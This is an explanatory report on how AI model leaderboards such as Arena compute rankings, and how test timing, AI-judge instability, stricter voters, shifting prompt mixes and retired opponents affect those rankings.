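# How the timing of tests, the difficulty of prompts, and the length and formatting of answers affect AI model rankings

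## What does a model's position on a leaderboard measure?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Leaderboards rank hundreds of these models from best to worst. Huang, Shen and colleagues note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) that leading developers use these rankings to evaluate and design new models. A model's position depends on the model itself, but also on which prompts it was given, who judged its answers, and the calculation that turned those judgments into a ranking.

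### Three kinds of ranking

The oldest kind of leaderboard uses a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions scored automatically. One well-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Until recently, the leading evaluations worked this way, adding up scores over many tasks, according to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026). The research group Epoch AI still ranks models on its *Models* page by an index built from many benchmarks, with the top three at 166, 164 and 163. The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, and much of what people ask for, such as a letter or advice, has no such answer.

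Voting avoids this problem. On Arena, the public leaderboard at arena.ai, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. This report calls each comparison a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and does not count votes cast once the names are known.

Human votes are slow to gather, so many researchers use another language model as the judge. *DashArena* (2026), a typical case, ranks eight models on how well they build interactive data dashboards, using 3,325 verdicts from an AI judge on 120 tasks.

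### From battles to scores

The simplest summary of a set of battles would be each model's win rate, but a win rate depends on whom the model happened to meet. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese-English translation with an AI judge, therefore reports a second figure beside it, in which a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. That figure comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena and most battle-based rankings use. It gives every competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

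P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability of a win depends only on the difference a − b. It is one half when the strengths are equal, and the odds of a win are exp(a − b).

Nobody can observe a model's strength directly, so Arena estimates it from the votes by logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes one row of data, with +1 in the first model's column, −1 in its opponent's and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so Arena also has to fix the zero point. Huang and colleagues report that it did this by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114 and scoring the others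 relative to it.

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 battles against model B, B wins 60 of 100 against model C, and A and C never meet. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pairing. The leaderboard's statistical model multiplies these odds, which gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, or a 69% chance of winning. A leaderboard can therefore rank hundreds of models even when many pairs have hardly met, but part of any score is extrapolation.

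Arena publishes the strengths in units borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If D is the lead in points,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of battles, with ties counted as half, since 10^(−0.025) is 0.944 and 1/1.944 is 0.514. A 15-point lead raises the expected share to 52.2%, since 10^(−0.0375) is 0.917, and a 100-point lead raises it to 64%.

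The base of 10 in the formula is easy to overlook. Arena tends to describe the conversion only as multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. That is right if the regression works in base 10, as it does in the Arena code reprinted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024). With the natural base, the multiplier has to be about 174. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports a 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth models on Arena in May 2026 and translates it into a 53% chance of winning. On the scale the paper defines, 50 points mean a 57.1% chance, which is still a narrow edge but about twice as far from 50%.

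### How crowded the top is

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. The top ten models were within 26 points of each other, and those in places 3 to 15 were within 19. The table shows the top ten, with the margins of error and vote counts that the Chinese technology news site IT之家 published a week later in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The last column is calculated with the formula above.

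| Place | Model | Arena score | Votes | Expected wins against no. 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | 53.7% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 52.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 51.6% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 51.6% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 50.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 50.4% |
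| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 50.3% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 50.1% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 50.1% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 50.0% |

In IT之家's edition for the week to 6 September, the top ten scores were even closer, spanning 15 points from 1,492 to 1,507. Most of the widening since then comes from two Google models at the top; places 3 to 10 now span 11 points.

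The top models' scores are close partly because Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which brings their scores closer together. On a version of the board from earlier in November, the top ten scores ranged from 1,526 to 1,497, a spread of 29 points. With ties left out, Arena shows a top ten ranging from 1,550 to 1,514, a spread of 36 points.

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. A different sample of voters would have produced slightly different scores, and if the statistical model is right, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. Arena used to calculate them by bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing new sets of battles at random from the old ones, refitting the scores and measuring how much they varied. The current code, which LMArena released under the site's former name, computes the intervals directly from a formula.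 With either method, the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes. In the table, the leader has 4,255 votes and an interval of ±10, while Claude Opus 4.6 has about twenty times as many votes and an interval of ±3.

It takes many votes to distinguish a small lead from a tie. If two models were compared only with each other, they would need about 4,600 battles before the confidence interval around a 51.4% win rate excluded 50%.

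Arena uses the score intervals to calculate a rank spread, the best and worst place a model could hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above the model's lower end. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap. On the leaderboard from earlier in November, the ninth model scored 1,497 ±4, an interval of 1,493 to 1,501. Three models had intervals entirely above that, so its best place was 4th. Nineteen other models, including those three, had an upper end above 1,493, so its worst place was 20th. A newcomer in 24th place, with fewer than 4,000 votes, could have ranked anywhere from 9th to 50th.

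This rule is cautious. In the table, the intervals of Gemini 4 Carbon (1,517 to 1,537) and Muse Wonder (1,506 to 1,518) overlap by a point, so under the rule Muse Wonder might be ahead. But that would require large errors in both scores, in opposite directions. If the two errors are independent, the 15-point difference has a margin of about ±12 (the square root of 10² + 6²), so its interval excludes zero. Overlapping intervals are a reason to withhold judgment on which of two models is better, but they don't show that the two are equal.

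### Comparing two rankings

Much of the evidence on leaderboards consists of two rankings of the same models, for instance one before and one after some change in the test. A rank correlation sums up how alike they are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The commonest version is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places a model moved. If five models are in the order A, B, C, D, E in one ranking and B, A, C, E, D in another, four models have moved one place each, so the squares of d add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

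Kendall's tau, the other common version, is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the same five models it gives 0.6, so tau and ρ values should never be compared directly. *DashArena* uses tau to test how many tasks its ranking needs. Rankings from random sets of 25 tasks averaged a tau of 0.810 with the full ranking, and rankings from sets of 100 tasks averaged 0.945. Eight models make 28 pairs, so the number of pairs ordered differently from the full ranking fell, on average, from between two and three to less than one.

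Both measures cover the whole list, so they can stay high even when the order changes at the top, which is the part most readers care about. In a ranking of 50 models, reversing the order of the top five leaves Spearman's ρ at 0.998.

### What the Bradley-Terry model takes for granted

The first assumption is that a model's strength stays fixed. When Arena opened in 2023, it used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of battles. It reasoned that most language models do not change once released. But a company that hosts its own model can alter it without telling anyone, LMSYS cautioned, so it began to list dated versions of these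 models, called snapshots, separately.

The battles also have to be representative of whatever the score is supposed to describe. Voters do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so it matters which pairs of models meet on which prompts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the scores can then be, at best, the closest fit for one particular mix of prompts. Pairs that meet often also have more influence on the scores unless someone corrects for it, and Arena's code includes a reweighting step for models with few battles. Arena's prompts are whatever its visitors chose to type, and were not sampled to represent how people use these models elsewhere.

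The strongest assumption is that one scale of quality holds for all prompts and all users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* argues that people's preferences may differ so much that no single number per model could represent them. Moondra and colleagues looked for such differences in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and found them mainly between languages. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last in a ranking based only on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hebrew. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because the comparison allowed groups with as few as 50 votes, far too few to rank 52 models.

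Researchers can check how well the single scale fits. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) does this for AI judges by fitting scores to some of the verdicts and testing whether those scores predict the remaining verdicts worse than each pair's plain win rate does. Where the scores predict worse, the paper advises against reading the ranking as a true order of preference. This test cannot detect a judge that is consistently wrong, because consistent errors fit the scale very well.

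### Noise, prompt dependence and bias

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives each model a strength for each prompt and defines its overall score as the average of these strengths over the prompt mix. A separate term covers the advantage an answer gets from its position on the screen, regardless of its content. A gap between two models on a leaderboard can therefore come from their strengths on individual prompts, the mix of prompts, or the position of their answers on the screen.

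Noise comes from having a limited number of votes. If two models are equally good on every prompt, one might still win 520 of 1,000 battles, which would put it 14 points ahead. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. More votes would shrink the gap towards zero.

Prompt dependence means that a real difference between models appears only on some prompts. Suppose one model wins 60% of battles about programming and its rival wins 60% of all the others. If programming makes up half the prompts, they tie. At 70% programming, the first model leads by 28 rating points, and at 30% it trails by 28. Either gap is larger than the one between first and tenth place in the table above. Every voter judged correctly in each case, and more votes would only make each result more certain. The remedy is to report the two kinds of prompt separately or choose a mix that matches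 the intended use.

Bias comes from the way voters judge answers. Suppose two models give the same advice in the same number of words, one in plain paragraphs and the other under bold headings, and hurried voters pick the second 55% of the time. The second model will be rated 35 points higher. Collecting more votes would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the bias, and changing the mix of prompts might not correct it either. Removing the effect requires changing how answers are judged or adjusting the statistics, for example by adding style features such as answer length and number of headings to the regression. Whether to remove it is not always as clear as in this example, because headings sometimes make an answer easier to use, and voters who prefer them for that reason are not mistaken.

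## Does it matter at what hour or on what day a model is tested?

The time of a test could affect a model's score because most testers reach the model through an endpoint, an online service that handles many customers at once, and the load on these services follows the working day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) charts requests to hosted open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Traffic is lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and peaks between 3 and 4 p.m., with stronger bursts on weekdays than at weekends. If busy servers gave worse answers, a model tested in the early morning would have an advantage over a rival tested in mid-afternoon. Rankings, however, treat a model as a fixed object that should score the same at any time, apart from chance.

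There is little evidence that the hour or day of testing matters. Identical requests often get different answers, but the answers differ about as much within one day as from one day to the next.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The first reason is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. A different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

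Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, a shared endpoint often gives different answers to the same request, because the server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. The chip rounds as it goes, so a different order can give a different sum. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A model's probabilities therefore shift slightly depending on who else is using the server. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that shift can change which one the software picks.

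Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, describe this mechanism as well established in engineering. Engineers have written "batch-invariant" routines, which are meant to give the same result whatever the batch size but are somewhat less efficient.

Sampling and rounding make answers vary, but neither gives any obvious reason for answers to be worse at busy times. Answers could get worse if providers took shortcuts to keep response times down under heavy load. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) lists several such shortcuts: shortening the prompt, sending requests to a compressed version of the model, or drawing tokens from a smaller vocabulary. These are all real techniques, but it is conjecture that any provider switches them on at busy hours.

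InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In the same statement, Anthropic admitted that three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, gives dates for two faults. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Both faults were active in the first days of September, so a benchmark run on Sonnet 4 then may have included degraded answers.

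So the date of a test can matter, but faults like these follow no daily or weekly cycle. Not all known cost-saving measures follow one either. InfoQ (2026) describes how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, discarded context from sessions that had been idle for a long time, to respond faster. Some users suspected that the real aim was to save money. In either case, the trigger was the session's idleness rather than heavy demand at a particular hour.

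### GPT-4o every three hours for three months

The most direct evidence for a daily or weekly rhythm comes from Tschisgale and Wulff. They asked the 6 August 2024 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, offers four statements about running two light bulbs on two batteries, only one of which is true. The model got a quarter of a point for each statement it classified correctly. The prompt stayed the same throughout, as did the temperature of 1. The test produced 6,930 answers, with a single one-day interruption.

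The average score was 0.632, and single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. Scores showed no significant trend over the three months.

To look for shorter cycles, the researchers averaged each set of ten answers and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. They shuffled the series 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm, and counted a frequency as significant if it was stronger in the real data than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Six frequencies passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. By the researchers' calculation, these six account for 20.3% of the variance of the averages and together move the score over a range of 0.139. The researchers interpret the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes over the week. They suggest server load as the cause but say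 the data cannot establish it.

I think the case is much weaker than the headline figure suggests, starting with the significance test.

The analysis covers 87 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant by luck, so a series with no rhythm should produce about four significant frequencies. If the tests were independent, six or more would appear about 27% of the time. A stricter test would compare each peak with the strongest peak at any frequency in each shuffled series.

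The periods don't fit the proposed explanation very well either. There is no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a weekly cycle acting on a daily one would instead produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours. There is a peak at 21.0 hours, but the predicted 28.0-hour peak has to be matched with one at 30.9 hours. They attribute the 9.6-hour peak to a half-daily cycle that also varies over the week, which they say should produce peaks at roughly 10.6 and 9.2 hours. But their own formula gives 12.9 and 11.2 hours, so the 9.6-hour peak has no good match.

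The 20% figure also conflicts with other numbers in the paper. A wave of amplitude A contributes A²/2 to the variance. The six listed amplitudes lie between 0.0144 and 0.0165, so together they contribute 0.00070. The variance of the ten-answer averages is about 0.0069, so the waves account for about 10% of it. The 20% figure would be right if the listed values were root-mean-square values, which are smaller than amplitudes by a factor of about 1.4. But then the combined waves would move the score over a range of about 0.20, not 0.139, so the two headline figures cannot both be correct.

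Even 10% may be mostly noise. By the paper's method, the weakest of the six peaks accounts for 3% of the variance, so four chance peaks of that size would account for 12%.

Comparing variances is a simpler check than Fourier analysis. If the random draw of tokens were the only source of variation, the variance of an average of ten answers would be 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The actual variance is about 0.0069, whereas a real rhythm as large as the one reported would have raised it to about 0.0080. Random sampling therefore accounts for nearly all the variation, though a small rhythm could still be present, since the estimate rests on some 700 averages and has a standard error of about 5%.

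### Fifty thousand answers with timestamps

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of answers, though the study had another purpose. It compared the same models through the API, which programs use to send requests, and through the chat website that ordinary users see. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran nine benchmarks on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking each system every question five times by each route.

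As a side check, they tested whether the time of collection helped predict which answers were correct, using the 50,173 answers that had timestamps, about half the total. For each model, they fitted a regression that accounted for the question and the route, then added a term for each hour of the day. This raised the explained share of variance by at most 0.11 percentage points. Terms for the day of the week raised it by at most 0.04 points. A regression with 23 extra terms always fits some noise, and with about 7,000 answers per model, chance alone would produce increases of roughly this size.

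This 0.11% isn't directly comparable with the 20% from the physics question, because they are shares of different totals. Averaging ten answers, as the physics study did, removes nine-tenths of the variance due to random sampling but none of the variance due to the hour, because all ten answers come from the same hour. The hour therefore accounts for a larger share of what remains. Tschisgale and Wulff's 20% amounts to a variance of 0.0014, which is only 2% of the variance of single answers. If they had averaged a thousand answers each time, even a trivial rhythm would have explained most of the variance. The total in the larger study also includes differences between easy and hard questions, which a study of one question doesn't have.

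These effects are easier to compare in points on the score. On the physics question, a rhythm accounting for 20% of the variance would typically move the score 3.7 points (out of 100) from its average, and one accounting for 10% would move it 2.6 points. In the larger study, the biggest effect of the hour was a typical movement of about 1.2 points, for GPT 5.3 Instant, and much of that was probably chance. That is small, but neighbouring models on a crowded benchmark can be a point apart, so an effect with a low share of the variance can still matter.

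The larger study could also have missed the pattern Tschisgale and Wulff propose, a daily rhythm that differs from one weekday to another, because it tested hours and weekdays separately. If scores dipped on Monday afternoons and rose on Thursday afternoons, the two could cancel out in the average for each hour. Testing for this would require a statistical model with terms for each combination of hour and weekday.

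One smaller experiment, reported in *Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026), did include a weekend. GPT-4.1 agents searched simulated particle-collision data for signs of new particles, and the researchers repeated the exercise over five days. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but the average results were fairly stable. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the researchers considered normal variation. With 16 runs per configuration, only a large effect would have been detectable.

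Testing a model through its API rather than its chat website made a much clearer difference than the hour of the test. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The order of the models also changed, and the rank correlation between API and website results averaged only 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% on the website. The researchers sent each question both ways within seconds, so the time of day cannot explain the gap. However, they could not confirm that the API and the website ran the same version of each model.

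### When the judge is the unstable part

In a ranking based on an AI judge, the judge also runs on an endpoint, and its verdicts can change even when the answers it compares stay the same. Zhu and Zhang found this while preparing to test whether a language model could tell from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They first set minimum standards for how repeatable the model's judgments had to be. The model did not meet them, and Zhu and Zhang never ran the planned experiment.

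In one test, the model ranked four solutions to the same problem by giving each a probability of being correct. When the researchers repeated the requests in the same session, the median rank correlation between the two orders was 0.40, below the 0.90 needed to pass. With four items, a correlation of 0.40 can mean that the third-placed solution has moved to first and the top two have each dropped a place.

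But the probabilities barely changed, typically by less than 0.01. The order was unstable because there was almost no difference between the solutions being ranked. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, and within a typical group the two closest probabilities differed by about three parts in ten billion. More repetition would not have made the test pass. In a simulation with 500 yes-or-no judgments for every probability, about 748,000 requests in all, none of 500 attempts reached the pass mark.

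In a second test, the researchers asked a judge to rank ten solutions. They sent 100 such requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same requests again. The judge returned the identical order 78 times, short of the 99 needed to pass. This 0.78 is a share of exact matches, so it cannot be compared with the correlation of 0.40. It is also a strict measure, since a single swap between ninth and tenth place counts as a failure. The judge chose the same winner 95 times, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order.

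The researchers first called this "overnight drift". To check, they sent the 100 requests in five sessions a day, at least two hours apart, and compared sessions from the same day with sessions from different days. They later repeated this over five more days and with judges from four providers. The table shows the median share of identical orders.

| Judge and period | Same day | Different days |
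| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, first two days | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, five later days | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen, in the comparison of providers | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Mistral | 74.0% | 74.0% |

Waiting a day made practically no difference for any of them. However, agreement within a single day ranged from 78.0% to 82.5% in the five-day round, and nothing the researchers recorded would have identified the worst day in advance. *Accuracy and Repeatability of ChatGPT Based on a Set of Multiple-Choice Questions*, which reports an older experiment with ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, similarly found that answers to questions about hearing tests varied as much over minutes as over days or a week.

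Zhu and Zhang also tested load directly by running a judge on their own server with batch-invariant routines, which should have made its verdicts exactly repeatable. When the server was otherwise idle, 1.28% of repeated verdicts disagreed. With eight streams of other requests running at the same time, 10.75% disagreed, which is within the range of the public endpoints. This is the best evidence that load can change what a model writes, but it comes from one model on one type of server and does not prove that load causes the instability of public endpoints. More disagreement between repeats also does not mean that the verdicts became less accurate.

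None of these experiments ranked models. The judge was ordering solutions to arithmetic problems, many of them practically tied. A leaderboard combines thousands of verdicts on answers that often differ visibly, so random reversals matter much less. If a model should win 60% of its battles and the judge reverses 1.4% of verdicts at random (the share of pairs that changed order in the next-day test), the model will win about 59.7%. Random reversals pull every win rate slightly towards 50%, whichever model is ahead. They matter more to someone who relies on a single verdict to choose between two similar answers.

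### Has the hour ever reversed a ranking?

None of these studies shows two models swapping ranks because of the time of day. *Evaluation of the accuracy, consistency, and scientific reliability of AI-powered Chatbots* comes closest. It tested two versions of ChatGPT in the morning, afternoon and evening with questions about root-canal treatment.

| Session | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
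| Morning | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Afternoon | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Evening | 82.2% | 85.4% |

The older model outperformed the newer one in the afternoon but did worse than it in the other two sessions. The differences were not statistically significant, and the reversal occurred on only one afternoon, so it could have been chance. Showing that the hour had an effect would require tests on many afternoons.

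The hour of a test can reverse a ranking only if it affects one model more than another or if the models are tested at different times. The second can happen with static benchmarks, because testers often run a new model months after its rivals and reuse the rivals' old scores. On Arena, both models in a battle answer at about the same time, and each model collects votes over many hours and days, so a regular daily pattern would largely average out. Slower changes in who votes and what they ask would not average out, and a slowdown or fault at one provider could still hurt that provider's models alone.

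The faults at Anthropic are a better reason to record the date of a test than any daily pattern found so far. They lasted for weeks and affected particular models, whose names did not change. Repeating a fixed set of questions over weeks might have revealed the faults, but repeating a benchmark at different hours of the same day would not have.

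## Why do positions on a voting leaderboard move over months?

The simplest reason is that better models arrive. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists at least four new models that joined the text leaderboard between 2 and 22 October 2026. An older model drops a place when a new one outscores it, and this drop is not an error in the ranking.

A model's position can also change when neither it nor its rivals have changed. Voters may judge more strictly, ask different questions, or compare the model with different opponents. Sometimes, though, a developer has changed the model it serves without changing the name.

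### Stricter voters

Besides picking a winner or declaring a tie, an Arena visitor can vote that both answers are bad. This verdict depends on what the visitor considers acceptable. If the two answers have qualities q₁ and q₂ in the voter's eyes, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept, the voter rejects both when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether voters' standards rise over time. They used 1,260,967 votes from Arena's public log, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions (dated snapshots or open-weight models). They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. They compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other dates, so a stronger opponent or a new version could not explain a change in the verdicts.

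"Both are bad" made up 17.1% of these votes on average, and its share for a given pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Across all battles, however, the share hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Voters' demands rose about as much as the models improved over that period, when a typical model from the later month would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from the earlier month.

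Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation on many subsets of the votes to rule out other explanations.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 |
| The same, adjusted for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
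| Open-weight models | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Same voter at different dates | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The table includes answer length because a company can serve a fixed model with new instructions or a lower length limit, which would usually change how much the model writes. The rows on individual voters show that sceptics replacing lenient early users can't fully explain the rise. Practice on Arena can't fully explain it either, because newcomers were also harsher from their first vote. However, voters are identified only by network address, which several people can share.

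The weak point is the prompts, because the log contains labels for each prompt but not its text. Nobody can therefore check whether voters judged answers to identical questions more harshly over time. The closest substitute is the set of prompts marked in the log as recurring often. The estimate for those prompts is 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, which is compatible with no rise.

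Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. That figure assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain under 3% of the variation in votes. If it could explain 10%, the factor drops to 2.7. One unrecorded difference could be how much a prompt depends on recent events. A model whose training data end in 2022 is further out of date when asked about this week's news in 2024 than in 2023, even though the question is no harder. Some of what looks like pickiness may therefore be due to the models' outdated knowledge.

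The cause of the harsher verdicts is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues suspect that people got used to better AI, but the average strength of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. It is also unclear from the votes whether voters came to demand more or became better at spotting mistakes. Voters were not harsher right after a battle with a strong model, which at least rules out a quick contrast effect.

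### Do stricter voters change the order of models?

As far as the data can show, the changes over time mostly affected whether voters found either answer good enough. Extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. The share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties stayed level. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model 66.7% of the time. That figure had no trend in 2024, when Arena collected 92% of the votes in the study.

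This is good evidence that stricter voters did not greatly reorder the ranking, but it is less informative about models with similar ratings. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs at least 20 rating points apart, and just 6 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten leading text models listed earlier are that far apart. Within the margin of error, the stronger model's share could also have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 percentage points over the 2024 data, equivalent to about 15 rating points with ties left out. The result is an average, so different pairs could have shifted in opposite directions.

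Stricter voters can also narrow the rating gaps between models, because Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, just as Arena counts a tie. Suppose the stronger of two models gets two-thirds of the votes that name a winner. If 70% of all votes name a winner, it leads by 83 points. If only 56% do, a fall about as large as the one in the 2024 data, it leads by 66. The order of these two models stays the same, but a strong model that collected its votes in the lenient period would keep a bigger lead over its opponents than an equally strong model that met the same opponents later. This is a calculated effect that no one has observed on Arena.

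This is a bigger problem for anyone who tracks how often users reject a model's answers. Of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes for a separate test, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so a company watching only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse. To correct for this, the company can estimate each month's general shift from pairs that do not include its model, then subtract it. This correction cut the average rise for the 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

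### A changing mix of prompts

Arena's visitors now ask about different things and in different languages than they did at the start. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese peaked at 16.4% in March 2024, the month Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

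Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on English prompts and 40% on all others. If a fifth of the prompts are in other languages, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% overall. If that share rises to half, it wins 50%. Against the same opponents, its rating would drop by about 42 points, which is more than the current gap between first and tenth place. With the shares of non-English prompts that Singh and colleagues measured, the drop would be 27 points.

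A real score would move more slowly, because the Bradley-Terry calculation pools old votes with new ones. If the model collected half its votes under each mix, it would win 53% overall and lose only 21 of the 42 points. A new model with the same abilities, tested only under the later mix, would score the full 42 points lower. Two equally good models can therefore get different scores because they collected their votes in different years.

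Arena has also deliberately changed the mix of prompts. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. On 12 May Arena started counting these votes, and over the following month it added the ones it had collected since March. The converted chats include earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more programming and more detailed instructions. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

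The new votes were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases by adding two columns to the regression that produces the scores. One marks a battle as a converted chat, and its coefficient absorbs the extra advantage of the left-hand answer. The other marks when a model comes from the same company as the earlier one. Without it, companies whose models people often choose for direct chats would have gained points just because their models had been used earlier in the chat.

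These corrections don't adjust for the change in prompts, which is right if Arena wants its scores to cover such conversations. A model that is good at long programming tasks will gain from that change. The converted chats also contain no ties, because Arena discards chats in which the user skips the vote. Leaving out ties widens the gaps between scores. A model that wins twice as many votes as its opponent leads by 120 points if there are no ties and by 83 if 30% of the votes are ties.

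### Opponents that have left

Arena retires some older models because it cannot keep them all in its battles. It stops collecting votes on a retired model but keeps using the old ones, because they still provide information about the models it faced. Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles between models that are often paired, partly because a retired model cannot catch up in number of votes. This evens out the influence of old and new models, but retired models still have no votes on newer prompts.

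Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between four models, A to D, on two kinds of prompts. The first 1,000 battles are mostly on one kind, and the second 1,000 shift towards the other. All four models stay to the end in one version, while D is removed halfway through in the other. The table gives each model's average share of wins against the other three, calculated from the simulation's probabilities with a tie as half a win.

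| Model | First kind of prompt | Second kind of prompt | Equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 48% | 67% | 57.5% |
| B | 72% | 40% | 55.8% |
| C | 53% | 30% | 41.7% |
| D | 27% | 63% | 45.0% |

In a simple case, all the early battles use the first kind of prompt, all the later ones use the second, and every available pair meets equally often. If all four models stay throughout, the order is A, B, D, C. If D is retired halfway through, its win rate stays at 27% and it drops to last place, although it would have done well on the later prompts.

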